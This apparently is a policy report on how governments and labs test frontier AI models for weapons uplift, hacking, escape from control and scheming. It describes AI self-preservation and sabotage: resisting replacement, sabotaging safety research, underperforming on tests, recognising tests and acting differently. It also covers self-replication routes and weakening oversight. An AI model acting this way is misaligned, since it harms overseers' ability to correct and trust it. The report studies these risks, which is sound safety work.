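The US government has started writing guidance for these studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801 on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order requires American agencies to use "SI", short for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

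The draft comes from CAISI and fills a gap left by AI 800-2, the earlier draft on automated benchmarks. NIST can still change it in response to comments, so a programme that starts a trial before the final version is published will have to choose its own rules and explain them. A final version could help most by getting different teams to make the same basic choices, particularly about what tools the comparison group has and how much time participants get, because two trials that differ on either point can produce very different uplift figures for the same model.

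Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines, drawn partly from medicine and economics. Among other things, they want researchers to use the same version of the model throughout a study and check whether the comparison group has used AI. They also say researchers should make stronger causal claims only when others can verify more of the work.

That last rule is hard to follow in weapons trials, because publishing the tasks could help someone make a weapon. One of their levels of openness avoids this problem by having an independent party check that the researchers followed their plan and that the analysis produces the reported numbers. A government agency with security-cleared staff could do these checks without releasing the materials.

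### Anthropic's thresholds

Companies already base important decisions on this kind of evidence. Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do even more damage, and the people in its threat model have more expertise and money.

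Anthropic protects its strongest models as though they have crossed CB-1. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model might help a capable group make a known weapon without helping it invent a worse one. But the CB-2 judgment depends on where Anthropic draws the line between these two kinds of help, and careful evaluators could disagree about that.

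Anthropic has also run trials with experts. Its system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports on 33 biologists with PhD-level training who wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Markers judged none of the plans fully workable.

This trial is better evidence about skilled attackers than Hong and colleagues' trial, because it used experts and a newer model. But it had few participants and tested plans on paper, and the company selling the model ran it. No published trial seems to have measured how much models help experts in a laboratory. Such a trial would be directly relevant to CB-2, because trained people are the most likely to turn a good plan into a weapon.

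### What governments have checked

A government has independently checked part of the evidence on models' knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that frontier models had become better than PhD-level experts at advising on failed laboratory experiments, and that models with suitable tools could produce workable designs for parts of some experiments. These findings support the companies' claims that models have become very good at the parts of biology that don't require hands-on lab work.

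DualChem has weaker government backing. CAISI helped shape the test but has not endorsed Scale's conclusions. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government should do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a view on whether any Anthropic model has crossed CB-1 or CB-2. AISI had early access to the Mythos and Fable models, so it may well have formed a view privately. It could publish one line saying whether it agrees with the company's verdict, along with the kind of test it used and how many people took part, without helping anyone make a weapon.

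## Testing threats to critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems a country can't do without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals and transport. Governments test AI models for threats to it mainly by measuring how well the models hack.

A plant's equipment is rarely cut off from the rest of the company. Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, run pumps and switch circuits. Uljāns and Blumbergs, who built a prototype network for practising attacks on such systems, point out that the systems now connect to ordinary office computers, which gives attackers more ways to reach them. A model that can break into an office network may therefore be able to complete many of the steps needed to reach the plant's equipment.

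An attacker can sometimes do harm without reaching the plant. If ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) shuts a hospital out of its records, patients suffer even though the machines on the wards still work. According to *Implementation of an ICS Ransomware Testbed*, the FBI's report for 2022 counted 870 ransomware complaints affecting American critical infrastructure, and 14 of the 16 infrastructure sectors had at least one attack. The sectors were already this exposed in 2022, before AI agents were any good at hacking.

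### What hacking tests leave out

Infrastructure can also fail because of AI that its operators installed. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent adjust the dose of a treatment chemical. A sensor fails and reads too low, so the agent keeps raising the dose. The agent's score on a hacking test would not have predicted this accident, because no attack was involved.

Even defensive work can cause this kind of harm. SimSpace, a company that sells cyber ranges, explains in *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity* that a security scan that crashes the controller for chemical injection is a safety incident, whereas crashing an office computer is a nuisance. An AI agent that scans a plant for weaknesses on the owner's behalf could crash a controller in the same way.

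Testers could measure this risk by running the agent on a simulated plant, feeding it faulty sensor readings, and counting how often it chose an unsafe setting and how often human operators caught the mistake. AISI's blog listed no such test as of late October 2026. The results would depend heavily on the plant and its staff, so the company running the plant or the industry's regulator is probably better placed to do the test than a national AI institute. Someone needs to do it, and S. 2938 would give the Energy Department a reason to, because the bill covers the reliability of infrastructure as well as its security.

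Hacking tests also miss threats to encryption. A model that found a flaw in a common cipher could endanger thousands of networks without breaking into any of them. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that discoveries by frontier AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, threatened the encryption that infrastructure relies on. The NSA and two other American bodies also said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems.

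### Single hacking exercises

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of data, called a flag, in a deliberately flawed program or website, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. Each exercise tests one or a few skills, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

AISI has 96 of these exercises and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown by difficulty:

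| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

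These exercises are cheap to run and show which skills a model has. But one exercise that happens to suit a model adds 12.5 percentage points to an expert score based on only eight exercises. The exercises also test skills separately, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines and remember what worked.

### The length of task a model can finish

AISI also uses its exercises to estimate models' 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which their success rate falls to 80%. It measures task length by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task.

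To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. In mid-2026, AISI's work on computing budgets gave an even shorter doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the same token limit. As of late October, its blog listed no newer estimate.

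Others have found similar but slower growth. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with help from ten security professionals and put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software engineering tests. The last column of the table shows how much the horizon would grow in a year if each trend held.

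| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | About 3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | About 6 times |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 67 to 91 days | About 16 to 44 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months | About 4 times |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software | 4.2 months | About 7 times |

Planning around the mid-2026 estimate of 44 would be a mistake, because it uses only models released over the previous year, and two of the largest jumps AISI has ever seen came in a single month, April 2026. A short burst of progress could produce a similar estimate to a lasting change in speed. The February estimate is more robust, because leaving out any one model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a two-year-old assessment would be nearly useless.

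AISI is also running out of hard tasks, since only six of the exercises would take a person eight hours or more. It says it can't calculate a time horizon without the token limit, because the models succeed too often. Until it has longer tasks, AISI can show that the newest models exceed a certain horizon, but not by how much.

### AISI's two ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can safely carry out a whole attack. At the start of 2026, AISI had two custom-built ranges. In both, the model started with access to the network and had to exploit a chain of weaknesses the designers had planted.

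The Last Ones simulates a company's office network, with about 20 machines in four connected sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Because testers record the last step each model reached, they can tell a model that nearly finished from one that failed at the start.

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It has fewer steps than The Last Ones, but it was harder for models.

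The Last Ones resembles an attack on infrastructure only in that a real attacker would often have to get through an office network first. Cooling Tower is closer, but some of its steps also take place on ordinary office systems. Idaho National Laboratory's *Controls Laboratory* describes an American facility with real control hardware from several infrastructure sectors, where researchers can see the physical effects of an attack. A government that wanted to know whether a model could damage equipment would learn more by testing it there.

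### Results on the ranges

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens.

The same version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office computing part, so its ability to handle the industrial part was not tested. Reporting only that it "failed the industrial range" would have falsely reassured plant operators. A better test would include a second version of the range that starts the model at the industrial equipment.

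AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but with only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models could easily be luck. In the summer, CAISI (2026) reported that four publicly released models with private weights had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

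The developer of Mythos Preview improved the model without renaming it, so a government that tested only the first version would have underestimated the capabilities of the newer one. Testing agreements should therefore cover important updates as well as new releases.

Small improvements at each step can also greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can often retry, so this is only a rough guide. But it helps explain how a model can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within months.

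An attacker can also afford to fail, since a full 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI. Someone who could try ten times without being noticed would not mind failing seven times. Nobody was monitoring these ranges for attacks, which is one of the biggest differences between them and a real network.

### From a range to a working plant

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without help, once it had access. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

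**Live defenders.** A real security team can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or shut the attacker out altogether. AISI's first ranges and Zero Energy had no defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours, which would have given a security team plenty of time to respond if it had noticed the attack.

The Last Ones did not penalise a model for actions that would set off an alert. A model can therefore do well on it by trying every possible way in without hiding its activity, which might get it caught within minutes on a bank's network. Testers could add monitoring software and record how far the model got before the first alert, as well as whether it finished. They would also need to know how often the software raises false alarms, since a security team tired of them may ignore a real one.

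**Physical safety systems.** Many plants have separate equipment that shuts a process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. An attacker who controls the main computers may still be unable to cause an explosion. But when a power station shuts down automatically, it stops producing electricity, even though nobody nearby gets hurt. Testers should therefore score damage and loss of service separately.

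A plant may use old controllers from several manufacturers, some with little public documentation. Models' training data probably covers Windows far more than these machines, so skill at attacking office networks may not carry over. But even a clumsy attacker can be dangerous in a plant. If a model crashes a controller by accident, a test range may record a failed attack even though the same crash would cause an emergency in a real plant.

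Real conditions can also favour the attacker, who can look for the weakest target instead of attacking the one AISI built. A small water utility with one part-time computer specialist may be more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a fair reason not to treat a cyber range result as a forecast. But the public used GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, whereas the US centre tests American models with them off. The lack of a catastrophe may reflect the safeguards, the defenders, or a shortage of people who wanted to cause one, and the sceptics' argument doesn't separate these explanations.

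AISI has tried to make its tests more realistic. In April it promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and in July it was using seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI also had models look for badly configured settings in its own live research platform. Testing on a real system avoids doubts about whether a simulation is realistic, but a plant operator can't safely do this on running equipment, because even a scan meant to be harmless might crash a controller. The next best option is to test in a laboratory with the same hardware and a trained team defending it.

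### The classified American benchmark

Executive Order 14409 called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber ability. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary testing framework was complete.

Very little else is public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmark and its thresholds were classified. The White House also kept the framework itself private, although it was unclassified and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official declined to say which metrics the tests would use or how the government would report results, according to Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework*. The administration had not named the models likely to be covered or said when testing would start (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*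 (2026)).

At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered and whether it would stop companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain because AISI depends on American companies choosing to give it access.

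The programme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a developer can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that the government need not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that companies can neither see the benchmark nor contest it. The NSA would presumably find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so the complaint applies most to models already on sale.

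There are good reasons to keep the test questions and thresholds secret. Published questions might reveal flaws that the NSA knows about, and developers could train their models on the questions. A company might also aim just below a published threshold. But these reasons don't justify hiding the type of test, the number of runs, the computing budget, or whether the safeguards were on. AISI publishes most of this about its ranges without giving attackers much help.

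Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the benchmark includes an industrial control system or contains only short exercises like those the best models have already mastered. If a model stays below the threshold, it might be safe, or the test might be too narrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". An independent reviewer with a security clearance could check the benchmark and publish a short opinion on whether it measures what the government thinks it does.

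### Testing a foreign model: Kimi K3

Governments can test a foreign model without an agreement with its developer. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI, as the US centre was then called, published a joint assessment on 23 July.

The speed made the evaluation less thorough. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark, so it was less certain than other models' scores.

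Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed that benchmark, ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest model with public weights in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code they like on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

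On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 could take over a whole network but not fully exploit a single browser flaw, probably because the designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses in it, while Chrome's developers work hard to make flaws difficult to exploit. This difference is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

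CAISI also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures hacking ability, not how easily a criminal could misuse each model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has released the weights. Because outsiders can run the model on their own machines and train it further, its July score is best read as a minimum.

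CAISI is an American agency and could have an interest in making Chinese models look weak. It had also found in an earlier test that Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's model from November 2025, lagged behind the leading American models. AISI's involvement makes bias less likely. Anyone with enough computing power can check the ExploitBench result, because the benchmark and the model's weights are public, but the Last Ones result is harder for outsiders to check.

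The assessment could not lead to the same actions as a pre-release test of an American model, because neither government had an agreement that let it ask Moonshot for stronger safeguards, and nobody can recall published weights. The result was mainly useful as a warning to defenders.

Shortly before the assessment, AISI had estimated that the best models with public weights were 4 to 7 months behind the best private ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Kimi K3 fits that estimate. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 reached by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. If the gap holds, models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could soon be free to download, without dependable safeguards. Defenders of office networks can do a lot to prepare in a few months, but plant operators have a harder time because they often can't scan or update their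 control systems without risking the process those systems run.

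## Testing the abilities a model would need to escape control

Hacking ability also matters for loss of control, because a model that tried to escape its developer's control would probably have to break into a computer. Testers can check whether a model has the abilities it would need to escape, even though they can't reliably tell what it intends.

### The inability argument

If every route to losing control of a model requires an ability the model lacks, its intentions matter much less. This reasoning is called an inability argument. Suppose a model can copy its weights to an outside computer but can't get the copy to run there. Self-replication requires a running copy, so before letting the model write code inside the company, the developer wouldn't have to settle whether it would try to replicate.

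The argument holds only under these conditions:

- Every route to the harm requires the missing ability.
- The test drew out the model's full ability, and the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.
- Nobody else, such as a thief, an accomplice or another AI system, supplies what the model lacks.
- People use the same version of the model that the testers examined, with similar tools and a similar computing budget.

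The condition about routes is the hardest to meet for loss of control as a whole. A model that can't replicate could still sabotage its developer's safety research or talk an employee into giving it more permissions, without leaving the company's computers. An argument that a model lacks the ability is therefore more convincing for one specific route, such as self-replication.

It is also harder to prove that a model can't do a task than that it can, because a model that succeeds only occasionally can fail every run of a test. AISI usually runs each task ten times per model, whereas a company might run the same model thousands of times a day.

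Models can also become more capable after testing. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) compared the best models running on basic agent software with the best agents from outside developers. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. AISI's testers should therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability only if it fails by a wide margin.

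A developer can no longer rely on the argument that a model is unable to escape once the model passes the test, or earlier, if testers are no longer confident that it would fail in real use. The developer then has to show that the model won't try to escape, or that people and software would stop it. Both are harder to show than a clear failure on a test.

### Self-replication

One way a model could escape control is by copying itself across the internet. AISI tests for this ability with RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark of 20 evaluations that cover the stages a model would have to complete. These include passing the identity checks that financial companies make on new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI runs simplified versions of these tasks in controlled environments.

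The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two frontier models had exceeded 60% on the same 11. The table shows the highest score any model reached at each stage in the third quarter of 2025.

| Stage | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | 80% |
| Obtain computing power | 84% |
| Start a copy on a new machine | 46% |
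| Keep the copy running | 70% |

D'Cruz and colleagues concluded that models did best at the early stages and struggled with the later ones. But the best score for keeping a copy running was not far below the score for obtaining the weights, so models were most clearly weak at starting the copy.

If one model had all four scores, and each score were its chance of completing that stage, it would complete all four stages in about 22% of attempts. A model with public weights could skip the first stage, which would raise the figure to 27%. Both figures are probably too high for the real world, where the tasks are harder and the model would have to avoid being noticed. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". It had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being asked.

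These scores come from models that are now more than a year old. If the best score had kept rising at the same rate, about 23 percentage points a year, it would be above 90% by the end of 2026, though the hardest tasks may take longer. But models have become much better at related skills, including breaking into networks, so AISI's 2025 judgement is a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

### Long independent work

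An escaped model would have to work without human help for days or weeks and correct its own mistakes. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed 42%.

The usual measure of this ability is METR's 50% time horizon, which is like AISI's 80% horizon for cyber tasks but uses a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it:

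1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the model six times on each task. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. It checks for runs in which the model cheated and rescores them where necessary.
4. It fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

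The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance at every two-hour task. METR at first estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

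The choice of tasks can change the result a lot. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

METR has raised its estimate of how fast models are improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the expanded task set, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

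By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the best models were too capable for its existing tasks, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

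If that pace continued, the horizon would reach four working weeks in about seven months. A safety argument that relied on a model being unable to work alone for a month could therefore fail within a year. It might fail sooner, because models sometimes complete tasks longer than their 50% horizon. Testers making such an argument need to know the task length at which a model almost never succeeds, which the 50% horizon doesn't measure.

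METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations they designed useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

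Models' poor judgement is only partly reassuring, because many steps in self-replication have a result that a program can check, such as whether a login works or a copy is running, and models are best at such tasks. Poor judgement would probably matter more later, when an escaped model had to decide whom to trust or how to respond to people looking for it.

### Automating AI research

A model that could do AI research without people might be able to train a successor with the abilities it lacked. Faster research would also make test results go out of date sooner. Testers therefore treat AI research as a dangerous ability in its own right, and AISI includes simplified AI research tasks in its autonomy tests.

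The best evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the success rates of coding agents on the company's own research tasks in 2026:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

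In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do on real research. The gap is large. METR's chart puts the best models' time horizon at about a working week, while OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

METR's explanations of its measure account for some of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas real work often depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result.

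Naam also argues that real performance is growing much more slowly than forecast. But OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's criticism is a good reason not to read METR's horizon as a description of office work, but it gives governments little reason to delay testing.

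METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but was very unsure of this figure.

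People still ran the research and mainly used the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

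Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

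The findings bear on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and was giving a personal view.

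In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

The inability argument is stronger here than for hacking, because models still need people for the most important research. But the evidence for that comes from companies that choose what to publish. To rely on it, a government would need the access that METR had and the right to see and use the redacted evidence.

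### Whether people could still oversee a capable model

Once a model has the abilities it would need to escape control, its developer has to rely on oversight, which means checking the model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating when something goes wrong. In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on whether oversight will become harder. The report draws on existing research and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities.

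The report covers four things that people can monitor: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that existing methods largely work for today's models. But AISI thought the features these methods depend on, such as many models' tendency to reason in text that people can read, were likely to erode, and that newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

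The report identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. One is already visible, as frontier models are getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. AISI also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on.

The experts disagreed about how bad this would be. Some expected future models to stop reasoning in readable text, which would remove one of the best sources of information about them, while others doubted this would happen. They also disagreed about whether developers could prevent harm just by watching a model's actions and blocking suspicious ones.

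The report's main conclusion is a forecast based on expert opinion and earlier research, not on a measured decline in oversight. Governments could track any decline by testing how often each new model's written reasoning helps a monitor catch a mistake planted by testers. If the rate fell from one model to the next, they would have a warning before this kind of monitoring stopped working.

### How much of the argument remains

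The broad inability argument no longer holds for the strongest models of late 2026, because it would be very hard to argue that they couldn't break into a poorly defended computer or work alone for a day. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every attempt, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during the summer. METR's latest measurement suggests that the best models can finish some tasks that take a person a week.

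A permanent escape is probably beyond today's models, though nobody should be very confident about this. RepliBench's scores for separate stages don't show that a model could keep a copy running while skilled people tried to remove it, and AISI's simulated networks had no live defenders. Models also seem to lack the judgement for some open-ended work and still need people for the most important AI research. But whether a model could escape permanently depends as much on the people looking for it as on its own limits.

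The argument is still useful for weaker models. If a small model fails simple hacking and replication tasks by a wide margin, a government can reasonably skip the expensive tests and retest it when the developer makes an important update. For a leading model, testers' time is better spent finding out what it does when it has an opportunity to escape or deceive people, and whether its safeguards would stop it.

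## Testing whether a model schemes

Most tests for scheming look for a model that covertly pursues an aim its developers or operators did not intend. S. 2938 defines scheming more broadly.

### Where the worry comes from

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who wants to earn as much as possible. The trader can often make more money by breaking the law, and if he hides it well, he looks like an honest trader who is unusually good at his job. OpenAI expects scheming to emerge because developers train models on several objectives at once, such as finishing tasks and following rules, and models have to trade these off against each other.

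The older argument of instrumental convergence holds that almost any aim gives an intelligent agent a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. An agent that wants to raise a factory's output can't do so once people have replaced it, so it has a reason to prevent its replacement, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Propensity Inference* that predicting what a language model will do from such arguments is very hard, and that experts disagree about how to apply them.

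A scheming model would need an aim that conflicts with people's and a reason to hide it, such as expecting people to stop the model if they knew. It would also need to know that people can retrain or replace it, and how much of its work they can see.

In some tests, the tester gives the model its goal. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that several of the six frontier models the organisation tested in 2024 were capable of scheming when strongly nudged towards a goal. This showed that the models could use deception as a strategy, but not that they had goals of their own.

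### Why a tendency is harder to test than an ability

Testers can find out whether a model can sabotage a project by asking it to. In February 2026, Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and did better than people. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls it "a significantly harder scientific problem" to find out whether a model would sabotage a project unasked.

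Asking a model about its intentions reveals little, because a scheming model would lie. Testers have to give the model an opportunity to scheme and watch what it does, but they may choose one that it has no reason to take.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI typically saw no misbehaviour in their first scenarios, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. This can lead to a statistical mistake called circular analysis. Suppose testers threaten a model with replacement and revise the scenario 30 times until the model misbehaves in 10% of runs. Part of that 10% is probably luck, because they stopped at a version that happened to score high. If they then remove the threat and run the test again, the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, and they may wrongly conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour.

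Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that training a model not to scheme might remove the tendency or teach the model to hide it better, and the two look the same to an outside observer.

### AISI's simulated AI company

AISI has concentrated on one threat model, in which an AI research assistant at an AI company sabotages the company's safety research. For example, a model helping to build a monitor for its successor might leave a gap that nobody notices. Companies already give models this kind of access. Anthropic wrote in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it used the model heavily for coding and generating data.

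The evaluation builds on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model, the auditor, tests another. It works like this:

1. **Scenario.** Testers choose the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model works alone or with a user. The purpose might be to make models less protective of themselves, or just better at mathematics. The method might be to write training data or to choose a monitor.
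2. **Workplace.** The auditor writes the user's messages and makes up the results of the tested model's commands. AISI copied the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the tested model would seem to be working inside Anthropic.
3. **Opportunity.** Every task can go wrong in a way that would protect the model under study. If the task is to write training examples that reduce self-protection, the tested model could write examples that teach nothing.
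4. **Second attempts.** If the tested model refuses or suspects a test, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
5. **Grading.** Another AI model reads the transcript, with notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario, and flags anything suspicious.
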